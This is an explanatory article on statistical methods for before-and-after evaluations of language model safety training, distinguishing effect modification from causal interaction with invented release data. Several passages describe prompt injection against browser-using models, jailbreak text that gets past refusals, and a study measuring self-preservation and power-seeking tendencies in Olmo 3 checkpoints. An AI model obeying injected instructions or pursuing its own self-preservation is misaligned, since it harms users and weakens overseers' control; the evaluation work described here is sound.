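# Effect modification and causal interaction in before-and-after evaluations of safety interventions

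## Before-and-after data when every release is treated

A before-and-after evaluation gives a system the same test before and after an intervention. A developer that evaluates its safety training this way across a series of large language models may find that the larger models improve more than the smaller ones. This pattern could reflect effect modification or causal interaction. Effect modification means that the intervention's average effect differs between small and large models. Causal interaction, also called causal moderation, means that changing a model's size would change the intervention's effect on it. Effect modification can occur without causal interaction, and the data that developers can most easily collect do not distinguish the two, because a developer normally applies its safety training to every model it releases.

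### Releases, interventions and scores

A release is a finished version of a model that a developer offers to users under its own name. Its size is the number of its parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Training runs in stages. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes a first stage on a broad mix of public, third-party and internally generated data, then a shorter stage aimed at specific knowledge and skills, and finally a stage in which the model learns from example answers and reward signals.

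A safety intervention is a training step or safeguard that the developer adds to reduce harmful behaviour. xAI's refusal training is a typical example. The company first trains the model on sample answers that reason about the company's refusal policy, then rewards it for handling both harmless and harmful requests correctly, so that it learns to tell them apart. Other interventions don't change the model's parameters. For an earlier release, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes putting the refusal policy into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests with the policy in place.

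xAI sends the model several thousand requests in six languages that break its policy, and has a second model grade each answer as assistance or refusal. The violation rate is the share of requests with which the model assisted. Grok 4.20 scored 0.00 on this test, and 0.01 when xAI added text designed to get past refusals. It scored 0.30 on AgentHarm, a public test in which models carry out malicious tasks such as fraud over several steps. Because scores depend on the test as well as the model, comparing releases requires using the same test for each. xAI reused the refusal test from its Grok 4 model card.

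Those figures describe the finished model. To get a before score, the developer also has to test an earlier copy that has had general training but not the safety intervention. The change, ΔY, is the after score minus the before score. If a model fulfils 60% of harmful requests before the intervention and 40% after it, ΔY is −20 percentage points.

Without the before score, it is hard to know what to make of a difference between large and small models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models that the company launched together: the flagship Sol and the smaller Terra and Luna. OpenAI trained them to avoid overwriting a user's data while working on a task, and on a test of that behaviour Sol scored 0.83, Terra 0.81 and Luna 0.73, where higher is better. Perhaps the training did more for Sol. Or perhaps Sol would have scored highest anyway, and the training added the same amount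 to all three. (The order is not even stable across tests. On requests about violent wrongdoing the scores were 0.934, 0.952 and 0.940, with Terra in front.)

### No release goes without

A before score removes initial differences, but it does not supply a comparison group. Difference-in-differences (DID), the textbook method for before-and-after data, normally uses one. The standard example is a 1994 study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger. New Jersey had raised its minimum wage and neighbouring Pennsylvania had not, so they used the change in employment at Pennsylvania's fast-food restaurants to estimate what would have happened in New Jersey without the increase.

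A developer that treats every release has no untreated comparison group. All three GPT-5.6 models went through safety training. When OpenAI introduced safe-completion training, which teaches a model to give the safest useful answer instead of simply complying or refusing, it used the method in both the reasoning and chat versions of GPT-5. Leaving one release untreated would allow a cleaner comparison, but it would also mean offering the public a model without that protection.

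*Factorial Difference-in-Differences* (Xu, Zhao and Ding, 2024) uses the term "universal exposure" for data in which every unit received the intervention, written Z = 1. Its main example is China's Great Famine of 1958 to 1961, which it treats as an event that reached every county. Mortality rose sharply both in counties with many genealogy books per head, a measure of the strength of local kinship networks, and in counties with few. In the simplest comparison, across 921 counties, the rise was smaller in the counties with many books, by about 2.3 deaths per 1,000 people a year. Xu and colleagues found the same structure in studies of the First World War, the Industrial Revolution and a reform of the Chinese bond market. Researchers in these fields often call the method difference-in-differences (DID), although most of the studies have no clean control group and it is often unclear which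 quantity the researchers meant to estimate.

Model size, written G, is the counterpart of the genealogy books for releases, with G = 0 for small models and G = 1 for large ones. Both groups received the intervention, which leaves a comparison of how much each group changed.

### An invented example

The eight releases below are an invented running example, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. The outcome is the percentage of harmful requests that a release fulfils, so a lower score is better and a negative change is an improvement. The data recipe is how the developer chooses and prepares a release's general training data. The developer settles this recipe before the safety intervention.

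| Release | Size | Data recipe | Before (%) | After (%) | Change ΔY (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Small | Old | 60 | 40 | −20 |
| S2 | Small | Old | 62 | 42 | −20 |
| S3 | Small | Old | 58 | 38 | −20 |
| S4 | Small | New | 60 | 20 | −40 |
| L1 | Large | Old | 50 | 30 | −20 |
| L2 | Large | New | 50 | 10 | −40 |
| L3 | Large | New | 52 | 12 | −40 |
| L4 | Large | New | 48 | 8 | −40 |

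The small releases start at an average of 60% and end at 35%, an average change of −25 points. The large ones go from 50% to 15%, a change of −35. The DID is the average change among the large releases minus the average change among the small ones:

DID = (−35) − (−25) = −10 percentage points.

Harmful compliance fell by ten points more, on average, among the large releases. The gap between the groups was 10 points before the intervention and 20 points after it (15% against 35%). Someone who had only the after scores might have credited all 20 points to the intervention.

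The unit of analysis is the release, so the comparison between small and large has four releases on each side, even though each percentage may rest on thousands of prompts. As Xu and colleagues point out, the DID uses only the difference between the before and after scores, so the calculation is the same as comparing two group averages of ΔY.

This comparison can be informative even without an untreated release. Shahn (2023), in *Subgroup Difference in Differences to Identify Effect Modification Without a Control Group*, explains why with the example of a state that raises its minimum wage and is the only state to collect data on quality of life. Nobody can then tell how much of the change among men, or among women, came from the increase. But if quality of life would have changed by the same amount for both sexes without the increase, subtracting one group's change from the other's removes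 that shared change and leaves the difference between the increase's effects on men and on women.

The same cancellation can happen with releases. Suppose the developer also replaced the grading model between the two tests, and the new grader lowers every release's score by five points. The intervention's own effects would then be −20 points for the small releases and −30 for the large ones. Both raw changes overstate the benefit, but the difference between the groups is still −10. Suppose instead that the new grader lowers only the large releases' scores, by ten points. The intervention would then have the same effect on both groups, −25 points, and the whole DID would be an artefact of the grader. The assumption that rules this out is usually called parallel trends. Shahn describes it as extremely strong and untestable, but neither stronger nor weaker than the assumption that ordinary DID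 makes about treated and untreated groups.

### The scores that nobody sees

Potential outcomes are the usual notation for describing what would have happened. A potential outcome is the score that a release would have had at a given size, with or without the intervention. For example, S1 was small, received the intervention and scored 40% on the second test. It has three other potential outcomes on that test: its scores as a small model without the intervention, as a large model with it, and as a large model without it.

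Xu and colleagues write these as Y(g, z), where g is the size and z indicates whether the intervention took place. They also add a label for the time, before or after. This section omits it, and Y(g, z) means the score on the second test. For S1, Y(0, 1) is 40. The other three, Y(0, 0), Y(1, 1) and Y(1, 0), are unknown.

| | Without the intervention (z = 0) | With the intervention (z = 1) |
|---|---|---|
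| Small (g = 0) | Y(0, 0): never observed | Y(0, 1): observed for S1 to S4 |
| Large (g = 1) | Y(1, 0): never observed | Y(1, 1): observed for L1 to L4 |

Eight releases with four potential outcomes each make 32 scores, of which the developer has eight. Sixteen are missing because every release received the intervention, and the other eight are missing because each release came in only one size. The left-hand column would stay empty even after a hundred more releases of the same kind.

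Xu and colleagues keep Z, even though it never varies in the data, because the effect of the intervention can't be defined without it. For S1 at its actual size, that effect is Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0), or 40 minus a number that nobody measured. Y(0, 0) is the score S1 would have had on the second test without the intervention, which may differ from the before score of 60% on the first test. If S1 also went through general training between the tests, and that training alone would have raised its harmful compliance from 60% to 65%, then the intervention's effect was −25 points and the observed change of −20 points understates it.

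The other index, g, is meaningful only if it makes sense to speak of the same release at another size. Xu and colleagues warn that we cannot meaningfully imagine changing some characteristics, such as a person's race or a locality's geography, so the potential outcomes at the other level are not well defined. Model size is easier to imagine changing because developers choose it. Still, "S1, but large" is clear only if we specify what stays fixed, above all the training data.

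### Two readings of the ten points

The −10 can mean that the intervention reduced harmful compliance by ten points more, on average, in the large releases than in the small ones, whatever the reason. It can also mean that size itself made the difference, so that if the developer had made the small releases large, the intervention would have reduced their harmful compliance by ten points more. The first quantity is formally defined as effect modification and the second as causal interaction. Inferring either from the −10 requires assumptions beyond the arithmetic.

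Researchers easily move from claims about effect modification to claims about causal interaction. In a talk on their framework, Xu and colleagues quote both kinds of claim from the original famine study, which Xu co-authored: a report that mortality rose less in counties with more social capital, and an interpretation of that difference as the effect of social capital on famine relief.

Which reading matters depends on the decision. A developer with limited staff for extra safeguards wants to know where the intervention works well and where more safeguards are needed. The descriptive reading is enough for this, provided that future small and large releases resemble past ones. In their tutorial on interaction, VanderWeele and Knol (2014) say that one reason to study it is to find the groups that would benefit most when resources are limited. This doesn't require imagining a change in the characteristic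 that defines the groups. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* uses the example of whether weekly religious service has a different effect on people born in Australia and people born in Egypt, which is a sensible question even though no one can change their birthplace.

A developer deciding whether to build a larger model, partly in the hope that safety training will work better on it, needs to know whether size itself makes the training more effective. *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators* (2017) makes the same point about a training programme that works better where capacity is higher. Before anyone spends money on raising capacity, they need to know that capacity is what makes the programme more effective. Randomising the programme does not settle this because, as VanderWeele and Knol (2011) observe in *On the interpretation of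 subgroup analyses in randomized trials*, investigators who randomise a treatment do not assign the characteristics that define the subgroups.

In the invented data, three of the four large releases use the new data recipe and only one of the small ones does, so the −10 may be due to the recipe rather than to size. A developer who wrongly attributed it to size would pay for a larger model and get no extra benefit from its safety training.

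## Effect modification and causal interaction

Researchers often use "effect modification" and "interaction" interchangeably, so VanderWeele (2009), in *On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification*, formally defined each and showed that either can occur without the other. He wrote for epidemiologists, but the definitions apply equally well to language models.

### VanderWeele's definitions

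Z, G and Y now stand for any treatment, second variable and outcome (VanderWeele uses E, Q and D). E[Y] is the average of Y, and a condition after a vertical bar restricts the average to the units that meet it. Y(z) is the outcome a unit would have if someone set its treatment to z and left G alone. Y(g, z) is the outcome it would have if someone set G to g and its treatment to z. X stands for any other characteristics the researcher wants to hold fixed.

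G is an effect modifier, given X, if Z does not affect G and if there are two levels of the treatment, z0 and z1, two levels of G, g0 and g1, and some value x for which

Let Y(z) be the outcome a unit would have under intervention level z. Among units with the same covariates X = x, G modifies the effect of the intervention on Y if the average effect of z1 compared with z0 differs between the groups G = g1 and G = g0: E[Y(z1) | G = g1, X = x] − E[Y(z0) | G = g1, X = x] ≠ E[Y(z1) | G = g0, X = x] − E[Y(z0) | G = g0, X = x].

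The left side is the treatment's average effect among units with G = g1, and the right side is its average effect among units with G = g0. The treatment Z must not affect G, because grouping units by a characteristic that the treatment alters tends to bias the estimated effect. Model size meets this requirement because the developer fixes it before the safety training. The average length of a model's answers might not, because refusal training could shorten them.

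There is an interaction between Z and G, given X, if for some levels of both and some value x

E[Y(g1, z1) | X = x] − E[Y(g1, z0) | X = x] ≠ E[Y(g0, z1) | X = x] − E[Y(g0, z0) | X = x].

Here G is an argument of Y instead of a variable we condition on. The units are not sorted by their value of G, so both sides average over the same units. This is what "causal interaction" refers to. Leaving out X gives the unconditional versions, which VanderWeele uses for most of his paper. Both definitions use differences between averages, and the conclusion can change if the researcher uses ratios instead.

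Suppose that S1, the small release that scored 40% after the intervention, had these four potential outcomes:

| | Without the intervention | With the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| S1 as a small model | 60 | 40 |
| S1 as a large model | 50 | 20 |

The intervention lowers S1's harmful compliance by 20 points if S1 is small and by 30 if it is large, so the interaction is −10. Reading the table by columns gives the same number, since greater size lowers harmful compliance by 10 points without the intervention and by 20 with it. Interaction is symmetric, so "size makes the safety training more effective" and "the safety training makes size more of an advantage" are the same claim.

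VanderWeele also says that an interaction exists when the effect of changing both factors together differs from the sum of their separate effects. For S1, the separate effects are −10 for size and −20 for the intervention, a sum of −30, but changing both takes the score from 60 to 20, an effect of −40. He calls an interaction superadditive if the joint effect is above the sum and subadditive if it is below. The interaction for S1 is subadditive because −40 is below −30. Since lower scores are better, this means the combination helps more than the sum of the separate effects.

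Effect modification, by contrast, is asymmetric. It concerns only the effect of Z, and G is used to sort the units into groups. When every release has received the intervention, we can't define the reverse quantity, which would compare the effect of size among treated releases with its effect among untreated ones.

Interaction in this sense describes the size of effects. VanderWeele notes that even a causal interaction need not correspond to a biological or mechanistic one. If large models do respond more strongly to refusal training because they are large, a developer still cannot infer from this what happens inside them.

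### The before-and-after versions

Xu and colleagues carry the two definitions over to data with a before and an after score. Both versions start from the intervention's effect on a single release, Y(g, 1) − Y(g, 0). Effect modification, which they write τem, is

τem = E[Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) | G = 1] − E[Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) | G = 0].

Causal interaction, written τcm, is

τcm = E[{Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)} − {Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)}].

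The first expression keeps each release at its actual size, so it involves two potential outcomes per release, while the second involves all four. Xu and colleagues say that τem describes how effects differ between groups, and they call only τcm "causal" because it compares potential outcomes of the same units.

The before score appears in neither formula, but it helps estimate both quantities. If there is no anticipation and trends are parallel, the DID equals τem. For it to equal τcm as well, a further assumption, factorial parallel trends, must also hold.

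The two quantities can differ considerably in the invented data. Suppose that each of the eight releases would have kept its before score without the intervention. Suppose also that the intervention's effect depends only on the data recipe, at −20 points with the old recipe and −40 with the new one. The average effect is then −35 among the large releases and −25 among the small ones, so τem is −10. But changing the size of any release without changing its recipe would not change the intervention's effect on it, so τcm is zero.

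Size may still affect the score itself in this scenario, and may be why the large releases started ten points lower. But causal interaction requires size to change the intervention's effect on the score.

τcm averages over all releases, large and small. Xu and colleagues also allow an average over only one group, such as E[Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0) | G = 0] for the small releases. This is the right quantity for a developer who asks what would have happened if the small releases had been large. It can differ from τcm if, say, the small releases mostly use a recipe that makes size more important.

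### Hair colour, exercise and sugar

To illustrate effect modification without interaction, VanderWeele describes a randomised trial of a drug's effect on hypertension, an example he had used earlier with James Robins. Genotype influences both hair colour and the risk of hypertension, but hair colour does not affect blood pressure. The drug's effect may still differ by hair colour, because hair colour is associated with genotype.

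Suppose the drug cuts the risk of hypertension by 30 percentage points in people with a certain gene variant and by 10 points in everyone else. If 80% of red-haired people and 20% of other people carry the variant, the average reduction is 26 points among red-haired people (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10) and 14 points among the rest (0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10). Hair colour is therefore an effect modifier, and a doctor who knew nothing about the patients' genes could reasonably use it to predict who would benefit, even though dyeing a patient's hair red would not make the drug work any better.

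The example also shows that effect modification can be asymmetric. Hair colour modifies the effect of the drug, but the drug cannot modify the effect of hair colour because hair colour has no effect on the outcome.

The converse case, interaction without effect modification, is a randomised trial of a weight-loss drug for obese children. The outcome is a child's weight six months after the trial. Sugar intake, X, raises weight, but it may also make children hyperactive, so that they exercise more. Exercise, G, strengthens the drug. VanderWeele measures both sugar and exercise from 0 to 1 and, to keep things simple, makes each child's exercise level equal to the child's sugar intake, so that G = X. The average sugar intake is 0.6. With Z = 1 for children who receive the drug, average weight is

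150 − 10Z − 5ZG + 30X + 5ZX.

To find the interaction, imagine setting both the drug and the amount of exercise for every child. Setting exercise breaks its link with sugar, so sugar intake keeps its average of 0.6 whatever level of exercise the researcher imposes. Substituting 0.6 for X gives

150 − 10z − 5zg + 18 + 3z = 168 − 7z − 5zg.

With full exercise imposed (g = 1), average weight is 168 without the drug and 156 with it, an effect of −12. With no exercise (g = 0), average weight is 168 without the drug and 161 with it, an effect of −7. The difference between these effects, −5, is the interaction between the drug and exercise.

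Now sort the children by the exercise they actually do. A child with G = g also has X = g, and the equation becomes

150 − 10z − 5zg + 30g + 5zg = 150 − 10z + 30g.

The two terms that contain both z and g cancel. The drug lowers average weight from 180 to 170 among children who exercise fully and from 150 to 140 among those who do not exercise. Its effect is −10 in both groups, so exercise is not an effect modifier.

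| | Full exercise | No exercise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug's effect if someone imposes the exercise level | −12 | −7 | −5 |
| Drug's effect among children observed at that level | −10 | −10 | 0 |

In the equation, sugar weakens the drug's effect by as much as exercise strengthens it. The children who exercise a lot would respond better than average to the drug if they did not also eat the most sugar. VanderWeele explains the result less specifically, saying that sugar adds weight while the exercise it encourages takes weight off. The term 30X adds the same weight with or without the drug, so it drops out when we calculate the drug's effect.

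The same thing could happen to a developer. Suppose that large size adds ten points to the improvement from safety training and a new data recipe subtracts ten. If the developer uses the new recipe for every large release and no small ones, both groups improve equally, and the DID is zero even though size has a real effect. More releases of the same kind wouldn't reveal the effect, since no large release uses the old recipe and no small one uses the new. Likewise, no child in the weight-loss trial combines a lot of exercise with little sugar.

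The hair colour result is more robust than the weight-loss result. Hair colour does not interact with the drug because it has no effect on blood pressure, no matter how common the genotype is. The weight-loss result depends on two effects cancelling exactly, which VanderWeele considers unlikely in practice. He thinks it entirely possible, though, for a substantial interaction to occur with very slight effect modification, or the reverse.

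### When the two coincide

Often the two quantities are equal. VanderWeele gives a condition for this in terms of causal graphs, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. The condition applies to the graph that remains after erasing every arrow into the treatment and every arrow out of G. If the treatment blocks every remaining path between G and the outcome, including paths that run against the arrows, then those paths carry no association between the two. In that case E[Y(g, z)] = E[Y(z) | G = g], and effect modification and interaction coincide.

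Erasing the arrows that leave G removes G's own effect on the outcome. Any path still open must come from something else, typically a common cause. The condition fails in the hair-colour graph because the path from hair colour back through genotype to hypertension stays open, and it fails in the weight-loss graph because the path from exercise back through sugar to weight stays open.

For releases, the release date is a plausible common cause of size and recipe. If later releases tend to be larger and to use the new recipe, a path runs from size back to the date, then forward through the recipe to the score, and it stays open after the erasures. The condition can also be applied with other characteristics held fixed, and comparing only releases with the same recipe blocks this path. In the invented data, every old-recipe release changed by −20 and every new-recipe release by −40, so large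 and small releases with the same recipe changed by the same amount. Effect modification and interaction then agree within each recipe.

They can still disagree overall, because the overall figures average over the recipes in different ways. To get effect modification, VanderWeele weights the conditional results by how common each value of X is within each level of G. Three quarters of the large releases use the new recipe, which gives 0.75 × (−40) + 0.25 × (−20) = −35, and one quarter of the small ones do, which gives −25. The difference is the familiar −10. To get interaction, he uses the mix among all units for both groups. Half of the eight releases use the new recipe, so both averages are −30 and the difference is zero. (Reading these numbers as effects still requires the assumptions about trends.)

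VanderWeele draws the same contrast with two regression models. One describes E[Y(z) | G = g] and the other E[Y(g, z)], and both have the form a + bz + cg + dzg, where d is the coefficient on the product of treatment and G. To estimate d as effect modification, he weights each unit to correct for X's influence on who receives the treatment. To estimate it as interaction, he multiplies this weight by another that corrects for the relationship between X and G. Two analysts could therefore use the same equation but estimate different quantities because they weight the data differently.

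The direction of the arrows also matters. Suppose size and recipe go together because choosing a large model, which needs more text, leads the developer to prepare the data in the new way. The arrow then runs from size to recipe, and erasing the arrows that leave size cuts the path. If no other path is open, effect modification and interaction coincide without any adjustment for the recipe. The −10 would then be a causal interaction, with the new recipe counted as part of building a large model. The eight rows of data are the same under both graphs, so choosing between the graphs requires knowing how the developer chose the recipe.

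It may also be possible to estimate one quantity but not the other. In one of VanderWeele's graphs, G and the outcome have an unmeasured common cause. Data on the treatment, G and the outcome are then enough to assess effect modification but not interaction. He also constructs a graph with two unmeasured variables where one can assess interaction but not effect modification. In that second graph, an ordinary regression with a product term estimates neither.

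### Randomising the treatment

VanderWeele set both of his main examples in randomised trials, where the researcher assigns the drug but not hair colour or exercise.

VanderWeele accepts a comparison between a trial's subgroups as a measure of effect modification if the subgroups are defined by a characteristic present before treatment. To call it interaction, a researcher must also control for whatever confounds the relationship between that characteristic and the outcome. VanderWeele adds that each characteristic will probably need its own set of controls. A developer who compared subgroups of models by size, release date and ability to process images would have to consider confounders separately for each characteristic.

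*A Generalized Framework for the Estimation of Causal Moderation Effects* (Bansak, 2017) shows that conventional analyses of such subgroups do not give unbiased or consistent estimates of causal moderation. It proposes a method that does under added assumptions.

If a developer withheld safety training from a random half of its releases, it could estimate τem without assuming parallel trends, but the large releases would still mostly have the new recipe.

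### What it means to change a model's size

Xu and colleagues conclude that τcm is "not a coherent causal estimand" for a characteristic such as race, because some of the potential outcomes are not well defined. An estimand is the quantity that a study sets out to estimate. They recommend τem instead. In their famine example, they suggest that a county's social capital (G) could increase if a large kinship clan moved there.

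A developer can change a model's size, but there are several ways to do it. Compute, the total amount of calculation in a training run, grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. A developer who multiplies the parameters by ten therefore has to change something else too:

| What the developer does | Parameters | Training text | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
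| Keeps the text the same | × 10 | × 1 | × 10 |
| Keeps the compute the same | × 10 | × 0.1 | × 1 |
| Expands the text in step | × 10 | × 10 | × 100 |

All three produce a model that is ten times larger. There is no reason to expect safety training to work equally well on each, so Y(1, 1) and Y(1, 0) could each have three different values for the same small release. Text and compute can also grow while the number of parameters stays fixed. This leaves G unchanged but may alter the model at least as much as adding parameters would.

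VanderWeele lists consistency among the assumptions behind his regression models. In this setting, it means that a release's observed score is the score it would have if someone set its size to the size it already has. This assumption is harmless if "large" refers to one procedure. If the label covers several procedures with different results, a large release's observed score reflects only the procedure that produced it, and the score a small release would have if it were large has no single value.

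Causal interaction is therefore coherent for model size once the developer specifies the change more precisely than "a bigger model", for example as "ten times the parameters, with the same training text, recipe and safety training". The choice should depend on the decision the developer faces. A company that always buys more text for its larger models has little use for the effect of parameters alone, and would do better to define G as the increase in parameters and text together.

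To calculate effect modification, τem, a developer only has to sort its releases into small and large and know the intervention's average effect in each group.

### Rival names

Authors disagree about what to call these quantities, so it is safer to identify them by formula than by name. The quantity is effect modification if G appears after the conditioning bar and causal interaction if G appears inside the brackets of Y. VanderWeele concedes that causal interaction could be called "effect modification by intervention", and that many researchers treat effect modification as one kind of interaction in a broad sense.

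In factorial experiments, where the researcher assigns both factors, the usual term is simply "interaction". Zhao and Ding (2021), in *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments*, use it for the average outcome with both factors present, minus the two averages with only one factor present, plus the average with neither. τcm has the same four terms. *Candidate Set Size and Voting Behavior* (2026) follows Bansak and calls this contrast both a "causal interaction effect" and the "average treatment moderation effect".

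Clinical papers tend to use these terms more loosely. Kowall, Stang and Rathmann (2025), in *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies*, use "interaction" for the combined effect of several factors and "effect modification" for an effect that varies between subgroups. They call a combined effect synergism if it is larger than expected and antagonism if it is smaller. Their "interaction contrast" has the same four terms as τcm, but they calculate it from the risks in each group. One of their examples combines a drug with a patient's genotype, which doctors do not assign. Under VanderWeele's definitions, this contrast is only effect modification unless the researcher has accounted for confounding of the genotype's effect. They also mention "effect measure modification", a name some authors prefer because the result depends on whether effects are measured as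 differences or ratios.

Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, describe yet another usage, in which statisticians say there is interaction when a regression model needs a product term. They contrast this with the view that what matters for public health is whether the causal risk differences add up. In their example, people exposed to both asbestos and smoking have a lung cancer risk of 35 in 1,000, which is higher than the separate effects would add up to.

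Course slides from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2017) give two useful terms for the hair-colour problem. A "surrogate effect modifier" is a marker for something else that changes the effect, and a "causal effect modifier" is involved in the mechanism. In their example of heart transplants and the risk of death, nationality is the surrogate modifier and quality of care is the causal one. The slides suggest "heterogeneity of effects" for a difference that might be either. Model size is a surrogate modifier in the scenario where only the recipe matters.

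In an early version of their paper, Xu and colleagues defined the "average causal interaction", with the symbol τinter, and mentioned "causal moderation" as another name for it. In the January 2025 version, they kept the formula but made "causal moderation" the main term, with the symbol τcm, and "interaction" the alternative.

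## Choosing what counts as before and after

The change ΔY depends on which two measurements the developer subtracts. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released copies of its open Olmo 3 models, called checkpoints, from each stage of training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested twelve of these checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters. In the branch for ordinary chat, the base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests in SORRY-Bench, a public set of harmful prompts. The rate was 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, and 3.9% at the end of training. If the final model is the "after", the unsafe rate fell by 35.1 percentage points when measured from the base model but rose by 0.9 points when measured from the SFT checkpoint.

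A developer can compare two checkpoints, one deployed release with a safeguard off and on, or an older release with a newer one. The choice determines what changes between the two scores besides the intervention.

### Two checkpoints of one release

Two checkpoints on the same training path share their size and general training data, but the stage between them rarely contains only the safety intervention. Olmo 3 goes from SFT to direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers, and then to reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* found 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and the DPO data. Ai2 thus mixed safety examples into stages that also teach general skills, so the difference between one checkpoint's score and the next includes the effects of everything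 else in the stage.

DPO raised the unsafe rate in both the chat and reasoning branches. The reasoning branch finished 3.7 points above the chat branch on SORRY-Bench, but *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* does not attribute the difference to reasoning training because the branches also differ in data and objectives.

The same problem affects helpful-only models, which developers train to follow instructions but not to refuse. Such a model can hold a conversation, so it is easier to compare with the released model than a base model is. But if the developer trained it as a separate branch, it isn't an earlier version of the released model, and the two may differ in more than refusal training.

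Developers also look at safety scores while they train. *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's technical report, distinguishes the safety tests the team ran during development from four it added for the evaluation. If a developer uses a test to decide which version to keep, the after score on that test tends to look too good. This bias may differ by model size if the developer can try many versions of a small model but only a few of a large one.

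### A safeguard switched off and on

Some safeguards work outside the model and can be removed without retraining it. Anthropic published a comparison with and without such safeguards for Claude models that operate a web browser. The threat was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

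| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards | Change, none to improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 2.4 | −9.6 |
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8 | 10.7 | 2.0 | −11.8 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8 | 10.8 | 1.9 | −11.9 |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 1.4 | −6.6 |

Haiku is the smallest of these model lines and Opus the largest, although Anthropic does not publish parameter counts. The DID between Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 is −6.6 − (−9.6) = +3.0, so the safeguards removed three points less from the larger model. But Opus 4.5 started at 8.0%, so it could not have fallen by 9.6 points.

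The model's parameters stay the same here, but the attacks may change. Anthropic used an adaptive attacker, which tries and combines different techniques over 100 attempts in each environment and may well settle on different ones once the safeguards are on. Replaying a fixed set of recorded attacks would remove this difference, but it would also make the safeguards look more effective than they are against an attacker who adapts.

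The number of attempts also affects the comparison. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 on attacks through a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the breach rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Comparing one attempt before safeguards with 200 attempts after would make the safeguards look harmful.

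System prompts are also easy to switch, but a comparison may change more than the safety instructions. In its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic says that safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests compared with API access without a system prompt. To isolate the effect of the safety instructions, a developer would have to delete only those and keep the rest of the prompt.

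### Older releases against newer ones

The loosest before-and-after comparison takes its two scores from different models. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the attack success rate after 15 attempts on a test by the security firm Gray Swan fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. This comparison helps someone choose between the two models, but any part of Opus 5's training could have produced the improvement.

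When Anthropic launched a new version of its browser extension, it compared the product with the original launch configuration, so both the model and the safeguards had changed. In the table above, going from Sonnet 4 with the old safeguards to Opus 4.5 with the improved ones lowers the success rate by 9.3 points, from 10.7% to 1.4%. The credit for this drop is hard to divide because the safeguards account for 6.2 points if we change the model first and 8.7 if we change the safeguards first.

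Xu and colleagues allow for data with new units at each date, which statisticians call repeated cross-sections. No single unit then has a ΔY, so the average change in each group is the difference between that group's averages at the two dates. However, Xu and colleagues assume that both samples are drawn from the same population. This assumption is reasonable for two random samples of a country's residents, but hard to defend for two generations of models when the developer redesigned the second after studying the first.

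### No anticipation

To state the assumptions, we need the time labels that the earlier notation left out: Ypre(g, z) for the first test and Ypost(g, z) for the second. No anticipation means that

Ypre(g, 0) = Ypre(g, 1)

for every release and both sizes. The before score would have been the same if the developer had never gone on to apply the intervention.

Xu and colleagues warn that this can fail when units anticipate an event and adjust. With language models, the developer makes the adjustment. A developer planning a safe release might filter dangerous material out of the general training data months before refusal training begins, so the before score would already include some of the benefit.

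Whether filtering violates the assumption depends on what Z covers. If Z is refusal training alone, and the developer would have filtered the data anyway, filtering is part of the data recipe and affects Ypre(g, 0) and Ypre(g, 1) equally. If Z is a whole safety programme that includes both filtering and refusal training, filtering contaminates the before score.

In the invented data, suppose filtering had lowered the large releases' before score from 56% to 50% and left the small ones at 60%. Suppose also that no score would have changed between the two tests without the programme. The programme's full effect is then 15 − 56 = −41 points for the large releases and 35 − 60 = −25 for the small ones, a difference of −16. The DID is still −10 because it misses the six-point drop that happened before the first test. Testing an earlier checkpoint wouldn't capture that drop, since the developer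 filtered the data before training started.

Anticipating an intervention can also raise the before score. A developer that expects an external filter to catch harmful requests may put less work into making the model itself refuse them. Switching the filter off shows what would happen if it failed today, but it overstates how much worse the release would have been if the developer had never planned a filter.

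### Parallel trends

In the same notation, parallel trends means that

E[Ypost(1, 0) − Ypre(1, 0) | G = 1] = E[Ypost(0, 0) − Ypre(0, 0) | G = 0].

The two groups may still start at different levels.

Other tuning between the two measurements is the most obvious threat to a before-and-after comparison. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) examined whether Olmo 3 models pursued things that are useful for almost any goal, such as power or self-preservation. It compared the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with the one at the end of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which mainly rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. The 32-billion-parameter model showed the behaviour in 27 of 76 cases at the first checkpoint and 17 at the last, and the rate also fell in the 7-billion-parameter model. A developer who had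 added a safety step in the same interval could easily have credited it with the whole decline.

Another is a change of grader, which distorted the DID in an earlier example. A reader of *Tracing eval awareness emergence* found a note in the project's files that a grading model had become unavailable and that different stages had different graders. The reader suggested this might explain part of a large jump between the base model and SFT. The author replied that the note came from an old draft and that the published results used one grader throughout. Developers can avoid the problem by saving the model's answers from both tests and grading them together.

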